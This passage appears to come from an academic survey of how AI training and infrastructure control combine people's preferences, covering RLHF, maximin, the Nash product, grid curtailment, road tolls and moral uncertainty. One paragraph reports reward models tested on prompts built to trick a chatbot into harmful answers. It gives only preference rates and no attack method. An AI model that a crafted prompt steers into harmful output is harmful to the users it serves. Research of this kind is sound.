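Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their methods on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot dataset ended up worse off than under random choice, both when the system maximized total welfare and when it used pooled training. Setting a floor on each person's welfare removed this harm but lowered average welfare, and the loss grew as the floor rose. The loss came mostly from a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. Conflicts were milder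 in the kidney and food data, where people disagreed mainly about how much each factor mattered. All these results assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of a few features of the answer. The researchers used 15 features for the chatbot data and don't claim that this is enough.

A floor of zero on each person's welfare requires less information than the sum of welfare does. Doubling someone's rewards doubles her welfare but can't turn a gain into a loss, so whether a system meets the floor doesn't depend on how noisy her answers are. But choosing the best of the systems that meet the floor does depend on that noise. Maximizing the welfare of the worst-off person, which Wojtowicz and colleagues treat as the highest possible floor, also requires a common unit of welfare.

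Some rules need no common unit. Under a *random dictatorship*, the system picks one person at random for each question and gives the answer she prefers. The rule requires only each person's preferred answer, so neither the zero nor the unit of her rewards matters. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences under this rule, and that a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as the rule does, to any desired accuracy. But total welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the maximum when a few people care intensely about something and almost everyone else mildly prefers the opposite.

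If the developer trains and uses the system on the same mix of questions, pooled training gives everyone the same expected welfare as picking an annotator at random for each question and copying her choice. If annotators always choose the answer they prefer, they then have no reason to misreport. Siththaranjan and colleagues had warned that annotators might have reason to misreport, since people can manipulate a Borda count. The two results rest on different assumptions about how the system uses the fitted reward model. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the system chooses each answer with the probability the model predicts, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a system that looks for the answer with the highest reward, as RLHF does.

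*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applied maximin to AI training, using several reward models for people with different preferences. In its demonstration, a model trained to give answers that were both positive in tone and short satisfied both the majority and the minority. According to *MPO* (2025), training this way takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. The lowest of several rewards is also their lowest possible weighted average, so maximin is equivalent to maximizing a weighted average with the weights least favorable to the system.

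Comparability poses a more basic difficulty. If each reward model has its own arbitrary zero, adding 4 to one group's rewards can change which group counts as worst off, as in the table. A developer can avoid this by measuring every group's reward from the same starting point, such as the answers of the untrained model. But maximin then protects the group that has gained least from training, which may not be the group that is worst off.

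*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) lists several other functions that a developer could maximize, including the Nash product. Another ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person α times the weight of the person ranked just below, where α is a constant. In the three-policy example, this rule picks A if α = 1, B if α = 0.5 and C if α = 0.1. It needs cardinal full comparability, which preference data alone don't provide.

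Differences in noise might not affect the Nash product's ranking if the data included comparisons with a common baseline. Suppose the baseline is a refusal to answer, which is worse than x by 1 for person 1 and by 4 for person 2. With the rewards as fitted, the gains over a refusal are 1 and 4 for x, and 3 and 1 for y. The products are 4 and 3, so x ranks higher, and doubling person 1's numbers doubles both products without changing the ranking. But if a refusal were only 0.5 worse than x for person 1, the products would be 2 and 2.5, and y would rank higher. A developer would therefore have to justify using a refusal as the baseline.

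*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooled training on an unrepresentative group of contractors already follows an implicit aggregation rule. It says the alternatives to pooled training make the rule more explicit, but that some of their links to social choice theory are still at the preprint stage.

### Choosing the comparability class first

Engineers who automate power grids, water systems and roads also have to combine people's interests, usually expressed as costs. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, recommend that engineers first decide which comparisons between people they can justify and then use the rule that these comparisons support. The decision may depend on what they can measure, such as how a farm's yield responds to water. It may also be political, such as whether traffic lights should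 favor drivers who have already been delayed elsewhere. Engineers can also choose a rule first and then collect the information it requires.

Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, turn this into a procedure in which the designer must report the comparability class as part of the specification. Their example is a grid that can't take all the electricity households produce with their solar panels, so the operator has to turn some away. We can illustrate this with two households that can each supply 8 kilowatts to a grid with a capacity of 12. Household 2 is at the far end of the line, where each kilowatt uses twice as much of that capacity. The table shows how much the operator accepts from each household.

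| Rule | Both lose the same per kilowatt | Household 2 loses three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total loss | 8, 2 | 0, 6 |
| Smallest loss for the worst affected | 4, 4 | 0.8, 5.6 |
| Nash product | 6, 3 | 6, 3 |

When a grid operator curtails household generation, it can use the sum of household welfare if it knows how much each household loses per curtailed kilowatt. If it can tell only which household a decision hurts more, *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Hall and colleagues, 2026) recommends maximin. If it knows neither, the paper recommends the Nash product, measured from the case where the grid accepts none of the households' power. The paper describes full comparability as hard to justify for households without a detailed study of what energy is worth to each customer.

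The Nash product's stability is a weakness if the operator learns that household 2 depends on the income, as with the disability in the earlier income-division example. The procedure also relies on invariance axioms, so Nebel's objections apply to it: a rule that ignores people's burdens isn't fair just because those burdens are unknown.

*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to road tolls. It uses the ratio of the best welfare to the welfare in the worst equilibrium, described earlier, to measure what drivers lose by choosing their own routes. A driver's welfare is the cost at which she would give up the trip minus her actual cost. The ratios below are for a small network with two drivers, one who cares more about time and one who cares more about money and distance. A lower ratio means that less welfare is lost.

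| Toll | Sum | Nash product | Lowest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.055 | 1.134 | 1.143 |
| 4 | 1.086 | 1.057 | 1.143 |

The sum is higher without the toll, the Nash product is higher with it, and the minimum is the same either way. The paper describes the maximin case as one in which utilities are not comparable at all, but finding the lowest saving requires comparing savings between people.

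The same team then simulated 14,178 trips in Zurich by business travelers, commuters and leisure travelers. Under the sum, raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 francs per kilometer made the network much more efficient. Under maximin, no toll in the tested range did better than having none. These tolls are so small that the study offers little guidance on what Zurich should charge. The ratios also depend on the cost at which people give up a trip, which the team assumed to be large. If the total cost is 10 in equilibrium and 8 at best, the ratio is 1.2 when people give up at a total of 20, but only 1.02 when they give up at 100.

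In their later paper on games, Shilov and colleagues extend the Nash version of the ratio to automated agents that learn from repeated play until none could have done better on average by always taking the same action. In one class of resource-sharing games, where payoffs follow a power law of degree p, the best possible Nash welfare is at most 2^p times what these agents achieve.

### Standards instead of preferences

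Hall and colleagues warn that eliciting people's preferences may be inappropriate for regulated infrastructure, where operators often have to use objective and verifiable criteria. A more radical view is that AI alignment should not rest on preferences at all. On this view, a system should meet standards that suit its role, as we expect of a doctor or a judge. The people it affects should be able to accept those standards despite their different tastes, and their preferences are at most evidence about what the standards should be.

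One reason for this view is that a choice between two answers is often poor evidence of anyone's welfare. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant may not know she needs to read about it, and a person who expects little may be satisfied with a bad answer, like the widows near Calcutta. Annotators also often don't have to live with the answers.

Some training data come from people who were told which standard to judge by. In a dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues studied, half of the comparisons asked which answer was more helpful and half asked which was less harmful. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer 52 per cent of the time. A model trained on the harmlessness data did so only 4 per cent of the time, but it was no better than chance at recognizing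 helpful answers. A model trained on both sets preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. They then estimated a range of possible rewards for each answer and ranked answers by the bottom of the range, which reduced the rate to 13 per cent with little loss in recognizing helpful answers. This ranking method resembles maximin, applied to standards instead of people.

Combining standards therefore raises the same questions about comparability as combining people's welfare. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains one person who has collapsed. The left-hand room has four residents, and there is an even chance that they are still inside. The robot's designers give a utilitarian theory 99 per cent of the weight and a duty-based theory 1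 per cent.

| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 |
| Duty-based theory | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Weighted sum | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because the theory with 1 per cent of the weight uses much larger numbers. If we divided that theory's numbers by 1,000, the weighted sums would be −1.09 and −1.99, and the robot would go left. Szabo and colleagues think that the difference in scale is real and that we can't remove it by rescaling, so they change the rule. One of their proposals ranks actions by the weighted median, which needs only comparisons of levels. Under this rule the robot goes left, and it would still go left if the duty-based theory had 49 per cent of the weight, however low that theory's score for going left.
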